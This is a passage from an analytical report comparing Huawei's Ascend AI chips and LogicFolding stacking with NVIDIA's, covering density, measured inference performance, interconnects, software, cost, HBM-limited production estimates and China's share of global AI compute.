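Huawei also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one when it reports 238 million transistors per square millimeter for the new chip. Counting the area of both layers halves the density to 119 million, less than the 155 million of its single-layer predecessor. LogicFolding fits more transistors into a given footprint, which can raise the peak performance of a package, but it does not get more transistors out of each wafer.

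### Huawei's case

Huawei argues that conventional scaling is nearing its limits for all chipmakers. Huawei's Tingbo He writes that the cost per transistor has stopped falling and that designing a 2-nanometer chip can cost more than a billion dollars. She argues that smaller transistors helped users mainly by making computations faster, and that shorter wires can do the same. Huawei therefore wants to measure progress by delay, represented by the Greek letter tau.

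Part of her argument for AI chips is that larger dies are harder to keep supplied with data. Doubling the width of a square die quadruples its area, and so its room for arithmetic circuits, but only doubles the length of its edges, where data from memory enters. Stacking memory directly on the logic would let the number of connections grow with the area. She says that moving data uses over 80 percent of the energy in a large AI cluster, so shorter connections could save a lot of power.

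One objection to stacking is that it puts more active circuits in the same space, which concentrates heat. Huawei responded with measurements showing that, at comparable performance, the AI processor in its new Kirin phone chip used 66 percent less power and the graphics processor 58 percent less, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). If an Ascend achieved a 66 percent saving, Huawei could double the chip's arithmetic performance and it would still produce about a third less heat.

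The plan is also gradual. Phone chips are small, use perhaps 10 watts and sell in the tens of millions, so they are good for learning a new process. Huawei already has test silicon for 2027 with the copper pads only 1 micrometer apart. It plans the first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, for around 2030. Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

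### The case against

Most of the doubts concern the move from phones to AI chips. An Ascend die is much larger than a Kirin die, and the chip uses hundreds of watts. In the yield table, about half of all stacks of phone dies would work, but at the same defect density only 1 to 2 percent of stacks of the largest dies would. Spare circuits, smaller dies, and a more mature process by 2030 would help.

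Testing each die before stacking would help even more, but LogicFolding relies mainly on bonding whole wafers, which can put a good die on top of a bad one. The alternative is to cut up one wafer, test the dies and place only the good ones. Sources disagree about whether China can freely buy the machines for this. Epoch AI lists them as free of export controls, while an engineering professor quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* says they are strictly controlled. The professor considers machines for bonding whole wafers easier to get, and Epoch AI lists those as uncontrolled too. Chinese companies are also developing their own bonding machines.

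Tingbo He acknowledges several unsolved problems. Existing design software can't treat several layers as one circuit, and two bonded wafers may differ in ways that upset their timing. She also notes that a system ten times as fast isn't much use if it needs ten times the power. The 2031 density target probably also requires a further advance. Ahmad and Wagner think it implies a third layer, some use of EUV, or much more aggressive DUV patterning.

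Huawei's competitors are stacking chips too, so Huawei may remain behind even if it succeeds. By Ahmad and Wagner's measure, Huawei's folded chips would reach 215 million transistors per square millimeter in 2030, slightly fewer than TSMC's N3P already fits in a single layer. They get 460 million for AMD's MI450X in 2026 when they count both of its layers, as Huawei does with its own chips. That comparison somewhat overstates AMD's advantage, because AMD's lower dies have typically held cache and connections rather than more arithmetic circuits, but the Kirin's lower layer also holds a lot of cache.

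NVIDIA's Feynman, expected in 2028 with two layers of logic, is the more direct comparison. Epoch AI puts the combined density of its layers at over 500 million transistors per square millimeter. The single-layer Ascend 970, due the same year, would have about 137 million, so the density gap would grow from a factor of two to almost four. Adding a second layer in 2030 could at most double Huawei's density, and NVIDIA should have made the same gain two years earlier.

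## Measured performance in benchmarks and real use

Transistor density limits a chip's peak performance, but chips in use rarely reach their peak. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published figures from its live service in which Huawei's Ascend 950DT earned about 37 percent as much per hour as a rival chip, most likely NVIDIA's B200. The 950DT has only about a fifth of the B200's peak performance, but it does better in this comparison because generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth. For training, which depends more on arithmetic, there is less evidence, and it is less favorable to Chinese chips.

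### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip reaches its peak only if data arrive as fast as its arithmetic units can use them. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 teraFLOPS in BF16, or about 70–75 percent of its peak. The tests used plain matrix multiplication, which is close to the best case.

A simple formula gives the limit that memory imposes:

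achievable operations per second = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of arithmetic operations the workload does for each byte it reads from memory. The table applies the formula to three chips in FP8, with results in teraFLOPS.

| Operations per byte | H100 | Ascend 950DT | B200 | B200's lead over the 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
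| 10 | 34 | 40 | 80 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 335 | 400 | 800 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,979 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 |

At 10 or 100 operations per byte, the 950DT can outperform an H100 that has twice its peak.

Decode, or writing the answer, is at the low end of this scale. For each token (a word or part of a word), the chip reads the parameters the model is using and the user's cache, which stores results from the conversation so far. An 8-bit parameter occupies one byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does about two operations per byte. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* gives a similar figure for small numbers of users, compared with the 200 to 300 operations per byte that chips are built for.

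Operators can raise the figure by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, it does about 200 operations for each byte of parameters. But each user has a separate cache, so serving more users together doesn't reduce the cache traffic per user, which can make up most of the total in long conversations.

NVIDIA's H20 shows that peak performance can be a misleading guide to decode speed. According to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), the H20 has 15 percent of the H800's FP8 peak but 19 percent more memory bandwidth, so it should be slightly faster at decode when memory bandwidth is the limit. This helps explain why Chinese companies ordered so many H20s, and why Ant Group runs very large clusters of them.

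Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips also lose time exchanging results with each other. Good software can give the chips other work during much of this time. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference framework, the program that runs a model for its users, can change performance more than tenfold on the same hardware.

### Tests of the Ascend 910C

The best-known measurement of the 910C comes from DeepSeek, which found it about 60 percent as fast as an H100. The evidence for this figure is weak. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* notes that DeepSeek has since deleted the reports and that no details are available. It adds that a 16-bit comparison favors the 910C, because the H100 can also use FP8, which is faster.

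If the 910C delivers 60 percent of the H100's performance, it uses its arithmetic units less well than the H100 does, because its peak is 76 percent of the H100's. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 910C reached 593 teraFLOPS, or about 80 percent of its own peak, but they take 60 percent of the H100's theoretical peak rather than of the 700 to 750 teraFLOPS that the H100 actually reached. Using the H100's actual performance gives 420 to 450 teraFLOPS for the 910C, or 56–60 percent of its peak.

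Huawei has tested the 910C in the CloudMatrix 384, a complete system that links 384 of the chips. The test measured how many tokens per second each chip handled when running DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) gives results for R1 and the related model V3 on NVIDIA's GB200, a version of the B200 for large racks. The H100 row below is derived from the speedups that LMSYS reports.

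| Chip and main number format | Prefill, tokens per second | Decode, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 8-bit integers | 6,688 | 1,943 |
| H100 | about 6,900 | about 2,800 |
| GB200, FP8 | 18,471 | 9,087 |
| GB200, FP4 | 26,156 | 13,386 |

The 910C nearly matched the H100 at prefill (reading the prompt) and reached about 70 percent of the H100's speed at decode. The GB200 was 2.8 to 3.9 times as fast as the 910C at prefill and 4.7 to 6.9 times as fast at decode. These ratios are rough because the two teams used different settings. Huawei, for example, let each user wait up to 50 milliseconds per token. When it lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, the 910C's decode rate fell to 538 tokens per second.

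The 910C has 95 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth, so bandwidth can't explain its weaker decode performance. The more likely cause is software, the links between chips or the time limit.

Huawei drew a more favorable conclusion from the same test. It divided tokens per second by peak performance and found that the 910C did better than published results for the H100 and H800. This ratio measures how fully the software uses the chip. A slow chip can score well, so a buyer can't tell from the ratio how many chips a service will need.

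### The Ascend 950 in live service

DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT are more informative because they come from real users and include a rival chip running the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They cover the afternoon peak on December 1, when the average input was about 98,000 tokens long. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports these results:

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
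| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | ¥118 | ¥318 |

HK01 reports that the industry generally believes the rival is a B200 or GB200. The revenue figures are based on the tokens each chip handles, priced at DeepSeek's rates, so they mainly measure throughput. On average, 97.2 percent of the input was already cached, which probably helped the 950DT because the chips could skip most of the arithmetic-heavy prefill.

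DeepSeek also published charts of decode speed at different numbers of simultaneous users. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a TMTPost column, gives values read off the charts. Each test spread the model over 64 chips and used a context of about 130,000 tokens.

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
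| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight users, the 950DT and the B200 are both mostly idle, and their speed depends on how well the software handles each request, but the hardware matters more as the number of users grows. The 950DT gains little beyond 64 users per chip, while the B200 keeps improving.

The table still overstates the 950DT's relative performance, because at equal numbers of users the B200 also answers each of them faster. At 32 users per chip, each user gets about 212 tokens per second from the 950DT and 328 from the B200. Interpolation between the chart's points suggests that the B200 could serve about 100 users at 212 tokens per second each, for a total of about 21,000 tokens per second, three times the 950DT's output. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* likewise puts the 950DT at about 30 percent of a GB200's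 decode throughput at equal response speed.

The results for prefill are similar. The 950DT reaches about 37 percent of the B200's performance in TMTPost's readings, regardless of how many tokens each chip processes at once, and 33 percent in TecnoAndroid's figures. A third of the B200's performance therefore seems a fair estimate for this model at either stage.

TMTPost puts the 950DT's FP8 peak at 804 teraFLOPS, or 18 percent of the B200's 4,500. That fits the version with 28 active matrix cores, while TecnoAndroid's figure of 1,034 teraFLOPS fits the full version with 36. The B200's lead in peak performance is roughly 1.5 to 2 times its practical lead, depending on which version DeepSeek used.

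These results took a lot of engineering. According to TecnoAndroid, DeepSeek raised the 950DT's decode speed 2.75-fold without changing the chip, from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, with slightly faster responses for each user. It improved the low-level code and spread the model over 64 chips instead of 32. V4.1 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. When more chips share the experts, each chip has fewer parameters to read from memory.

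DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, so it isn't a neutral tester, though it published figures in which Huawei's chip clearly loses. More importantly, DeepSeek designed both the model and the software with this hardware in mind, so other companies' models may run less well on it.

Independent tests of the 950 are still narrow. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, timed memory reads on a 950PR while running an increasing number of parallel tasks. The time rose from 182 nanoseconds with 56 tasks to 391 with 64, which suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores and runs any further tasks in a second round. That fits a version with 28 matrix cores, since each comes with two vector cores. Shan and Patel also explain that Huawei grades its dies and memory by quality and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. Two chips sold as a 950PR can therefore differ in both memory bandwidth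 and arithmetic speed.

Huawei says its 950PR card is 2.87 times as fast as NVIDIA's H20 in FP4, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can verify this because the H20 does not support FP4 natively.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has tried to replace peak performance with a measure closer to real use. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on November 9, 2026. The Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once from AI agents, which are programs that work through long tasks in many steps.

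The Index is calculated for one standard workload, which *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic performance, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links to other chips and support for short number formats.

By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300, the rack version of the B300, has eight times the capacity of an H200, although its FP8 peak is only about 2.5 times as high. Bandwidth rose by a factor of only 1.7, so most of the gain must come from other parts of the calculation, such as larger memory, FP4 and fast links among 72 chips.

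Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the Index to estimates of all AI chips sold. Total inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while 8-bit peak performance grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of the capacity in mid-2026 and Google's TPU v7 about 14 percent. The remaining 13 percent or so came from all other chips, including older NVIDIA models, so the Chinese share must be well below that.

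The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. Based on memory alone, the 950DT would probably score much closer to the H200 than to the GB300, though Huawei's larger networks could make up the difference.

A low score would be consistent with DeepSeek's results, because the Index assumes much longer contexts and ignores software quality. Its estimates can also be far from real performance. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with the Chinese model Kimi K3, actual throughput was about half the calculated figure. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's progress on the Index to slow, with Rubin offering about 2.2 times the GB300's capacity.

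### Linking chips into larger systems

Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, where it makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. The table shows the largest group of chips connected by each system's fastest network. Bandwidth is in terabytes per second in each direction.

| System | Chips | Bandwidth per chip | Can all chips communicate at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
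| NVIDIA NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | yes |
| NVIDIA NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | no |

SemiAnalysis calculates that, on paper, a CloudMatrix 384 has almost twice the BF16 peak performance of a GB200 NVL72, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Each Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips.

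The Atlas 950 connects more chips but gives up uniform speed between them. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the full system. Neighboring chips have short, direct connections, while traffic between distant chips passes through several shared links that can become congested. The 1 terabyte per second in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it more slowly.

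NVIDIA's network also slows down, but in a single step at the edge of the rack. Inside the rack, every chip can send 900 gigabytes per second simultaneously. Between racks, the rate falls to 100 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's software therefore keeps the heaviest communication inside the rack where possible, which is easier when each chip is powerful.

Mixture-of-experts models suit Huawei's design well. Spreading the experts over many chips creates many messages, but Huawei says 96 percent of them are only two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the width of its links. Congestion could badly slow other workloads. Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth, which is how much data can pass between its two halves, and outsiders need that figure to judge how severe the congestion would be.

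Larger systems also use more power, and the 910C does about half as much arithmetic per watt as the B200. By Blablová and Rahman's ratings, 384 Ascend 910Cs draw up to 269 kilowatts, while 72 B200s draw up to 72 kilowatts.

The rest of the system also draws power. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or nearly 550 kilowatts each, which is twice the combined rating of the Ascend chips in each system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* predicts that Huawei's next systems will be considerably less competitive wherever customers can buy from NVIDIA or AMD, because of how much power they consume. Systems with more chips also have more switches and optical parts that can fail.

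### Software and training

Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western chips. The first model reported to be trained entirely on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which iFLYTEK released in January 2024. Ríos and colleagues found that developers often don't say which chips they use, so counts like this are incomplete.

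Huawei has also trained language models on Ascend chips. The runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used several thousand chips, while the largest training runs elsewhere used hundreds of thousands, according to Blablová and Rahman.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek then went back to NVIDIA.

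Software is a large part of the problem. NVIDIA's CUDA had a head start of more than a decade on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Inference needs less software support than training, so ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and keep their NVIDIA chips for training.

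CANN's position improved in 2026. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. One of them, TileLang, lets developers write code once and has each chipmaker adapt it to its own hardware. In December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the framework behind its live service. It runs on both Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* expects it to spare smaller teams much of the work of adapting their models.

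Experts disagree about how far Huawei's software still trails Nvidia's. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI, writing a month earlier, considered Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both could be right, because DeepSeek has engineers who can rewrite low-level code and most companies do not.

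NVIDIA's software doesn't always work well from the start either. SemiAnalysis had to fix part of NVIDIA's inference software to run DeepSeek V4, while Huawei demonstrated support for the model on the day of its release.

The clearest successes for Chinese chips in 2026 are in inference. They include DeepSeek's service and GLM-5.3 Flash, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu that runs on domestic chips. Alderson, in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, sees this as a sign of the hardware's limits. He argues that inference is now largely solved, since AMD, Google and Amazon all have competitive chips for it and OpenAI is developing its own.

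Training is a harder test because it requires far more arithmetic, where NVIDIA's lead is largest. Huawei does not expect Chinese developers to begin training on the 950DT until 2027. Tom's Hardware suggests that the slow adoption of the Atlas 950 may be due to short supply or the chip's new architecture, which requires developers to redesign much of their software.

### Performance per dollar

In 2022, the Ascend 910B and the H100 offered about the same peak performance per dollar. For its 2026 comparison, Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000 for NVIDIA's B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 performance per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

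The next table uses these prices, along with Blablová and Rahman's for 2022, to show what changed. Performance is in FP16, and the B300 is the server version.

| Chip | Assumed price | GigaFLOPS per dollar | Megabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | $16,000 | 24 | 100 |
| H100 | $44,000 | 22 | 76 |
| Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 27 | 200 |
| B300 | $40,000 | 56 | 200 |

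Huawei's 16-bit performance per dollar has hardly changed in four years, while NVIDIA's has more than doubled. Huawei doubled its bandwidth per dollar but lost the small lead it had in 2022. The shift is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold across the market was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips came to dominate sales.

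DeepSeek's revenue figures suggest a smaller gap for inference than the FP4 comparison does. If its NVIDIA chips cost twice as much as the 950DT, they earn about 1.35 times as much per dollar of purchase price. This estimate is rough because Huawei's price is uncertain and Chinese buyers may not pay American prices for NVIDIA chips. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose what it pays for chips, energy or maintenance. TecnoAndroid thinks that lower server costs in China let DeepSeek recover its investment in Huawei hardware about as quickly as in NVIDIA's.

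## Chips produced, sold and installed

A company's yearly output of compute is the performance of each chip times the number it makes. Huawei trails NVIDIA in both, and in 2026 it will probably produce less than 4 percent as much compute. But Huawei's share of chip sales in China has risen from about 16 to 28 percent in a year, partly because NVIDIA now sells far fewer chips there.

### Output in 2026

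Epoch AI gives these median estimates for 2026, in H100-equivalents. The middle column follows from the other two.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |
| NVIDIA's lead | 3.9 times | 6.6 times | 26 times |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to 25. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much compute as NVIDIA.

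The conversion uses peak FP8 performance (FP16 for the 910C), so it leaves out NVIDIA's extra advantage in FP4. It also leaves out memory bandwidth, and Huawei would do slightly better if that were included. Calculated from Epoch AI's figures, the combined bandwidth of all the Ascends made in 2026 is between 5 and 6 percent of NVIDIA's total.

These figures compare two companies, not two countries. NVIDIA sells its chips worldwide, including in China. The comparison also leaves out Google, AMD and Amazon on the American side and designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba on the Chinese side.

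### How memory limits the number of Ascends

Epoch AI estimates Ascend production from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it considers the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies are only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and American controls restrict imports. Each version of the Ascend needs a particular kind of memory, so Epoch AI can estimate each version's output separately. The last column converts the chips to H100-equivalents at the usual rates, about 0.76 for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950.

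| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind in phones and laptops, which is slower than HBM but already made in large amounts in China. The figure of 750,000 comes from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's plans. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Both reports describe Huawei's plans, and Huawei may not meet them.

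The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. If a fifth of packages failed, production up to the end of 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes. Each 910C needs 128 gigabytes, so the rest is enough for:

(45 million × 0.8) ÷ 128 = 280,000 chips

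Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei probably used some smuggled HBM in 2025, which would have left more of the stockpile for 2026. It expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

Chinese HBM comes mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, with a smaller amount from XMC. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Most of this growth comes too late to increase chip production in 2026. Epoch AI treats the figures as year-end rates and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, which together cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The estimate also assumes that Huawei uses Chinese HBM in the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. If each chip used 144 gigabytes instead, the same memory would be enough for only about 160,000 chips.

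The amount of smuggled HBM is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply smugglers, counting unusually high revenue as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on that result. Without any smuggled HBM in either year, Huawei's 2026 output would fall by about 18 percent, and NVIDIA's lead would rise from 26 times to about 32 times.

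Huawei still depends heavily on foreign memory. Chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM provide about 40 percent of its estimated compute in 2026.

### Why estimates for 2025 differ

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

| Source | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | at most 200,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |
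| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, who gave it to Congress in June 2025 as an upper limit on Huawei's production capacity. It is almost certainly too low as a count of all the chips Huawei shipped. The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in China in the first half of 2025, and Patel and colleagues put its 2024 shipments at 507,000, mostly of the older 910B.

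The estimates most likely differ because Kessler was describing what Chinese factories could make, while the higher figures also include chips with foreign dies. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei could therefore ship several times as many chips as it could with Chinese-made dies alone.

The higher estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. McGuire deliberately assumed a generous 800,000 and still found that Huawei's output would be only about 5 percent of NVIDIA's.

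Counting chips also exaggerates Huawei's growth. Patel and colleagues estimate that 653,000 of the 805,000 chips in 2025 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, the total was about 0.55 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips would grow by 86 percent in 2026, but on that assumption their compute would grow by about 60 percent, because half of the new chips are 950PRs, which have lower peak performance than the 910C. In Epoch AI's estimates, NVIDIA's sales rise by only 31 percent, from 4.5 to 5.9 million chips, but its newer chips are much more powerful than the ones they replace.

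### Sales inside China

Huawei looks much stronger in its home market. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. The 2025 column below is approximate, calculated from the article's growth rates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1.21 million (64%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 300,000 (16%) | 572,000 (28%) |
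| All others | 390,000 (20%) | 758,000 (38%) |
| Total | 1.9 million | 2.008 million |

Among the others, Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of the market in 2026, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent.

Huawei gained market share even though its best chip fell further behind NVIDIA's in peak performance. If Huawei and the smaller companies had sold only as many chips as a year earlier, the fall in NVIDIA's sales would still have raised Huawei's share from 16 to about 22 percent. Huawei did sell many more chips, but its best one by total processing performance (TPP) was the 910C in both periods. NVIDIA moved from the B200, with 3 times the 910C's TPP, to the B300, with 4.5 times.

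The American and Chinese governments have both pushed down NVIDIA's sales in China. American export controls limit which chips NVIDIA can sell there, and Beijing requires Chinese companies to get approval before they import the rest. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic chips. It also quotes Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, as saying in May 2026 that the company had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market.

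Huang's remark suggests that few H200s had reached China by then, four months after the US government began reviewing sales case by case. IDC doesn't break down NVIDIA's total of 678,000 by model or say whether it includes smuggled B200s and B300s.

Without that breakdown, nobody can tell which company supplied more compute. NVIDIA's chips would total about 0.1 million H100-equivalents if they were all H20s and 0.68 million if they were all H200s. Huawei's would total 0.29 million if they were all 950PRs and 0.43 million if they were all 910Cs.

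NVIDIA shipped 19 percent more chips in China than Huawei over the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Huawei had claimed in February that its Ascend chips were already outselling NVIDIA's, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, but it may have been using a different period or measure.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of China's own production. It reports that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including domestically made chips.

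China's share of the number of chips is higher, at about 18 percent, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The average chip that went to China therefore had about half the peak performance of the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51

The American share of new compute is growing. According to Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures alone don't show that China's share fell, because other countries' shares could have fallen instead.

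An older method, which counts known computing clusters, gives a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI later expanded the dataset to 786. Of these, 482 have a confirmed location and known performance. The United States had 77.6 percent of the combined FP16 performance of those 482 systems and China had 10.8 percent, according to Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*. However, Chinese companies disclose little about their clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds.

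### Smuggled and rented chips

Customs records can miss chips smuggled into China through other countries. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* excludes smuggled chips, so its figure for China could be about a third too low.

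Some of the evidence for chip smuggling comes from mismatched trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so the mismatch supports the $3 billion estimate but doesn't prove it.

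Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centers abroad, which neither customs data nor Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is all the cloud capacity that American AI labs don't rent. The lower limit is based on reported rentals and is probably closer to the truth.

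Estimates of all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including rented and smuggled chips, differ widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted every source of supply and estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. IFP more recently estimated 4.6 million, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews. Growth between the two estimates may explain some of the difference, but the uncertainty about smuggling and rental is large enough to explain most of it.

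ChinaTalk also tried to check its estimate by counting workloads instead of chips:

1. Running AI models for Chinese users would keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this takes 431,000.
3. Training takes another 128,000, for a total of about 559,000.
4. If only a fifth of China's chips are in use at any moment, the country must have about 2.8 million.

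The match with the supply-side figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the last step, the assumed share of chips in use. ChinaTalk considers any share from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. Low use is at least plausible. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) mentions an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that GPUs in China's computing centers are busy less than 30 percent of the time on average.

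Even IFP's higher figure is about a tenth of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites tracked by Epoch AI had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access could reduce the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 hardly affects a Chinese company as long as it can rent B300s in Malaysia.

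### Huawei's data center at Horinger

National totals may matter less than how much compute one developer can use at once. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argues that the decisive issue is whether China can concentrate enough of its accelerators in one AI lab. Only three of the large sites in Liang's article are in China.

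Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images:

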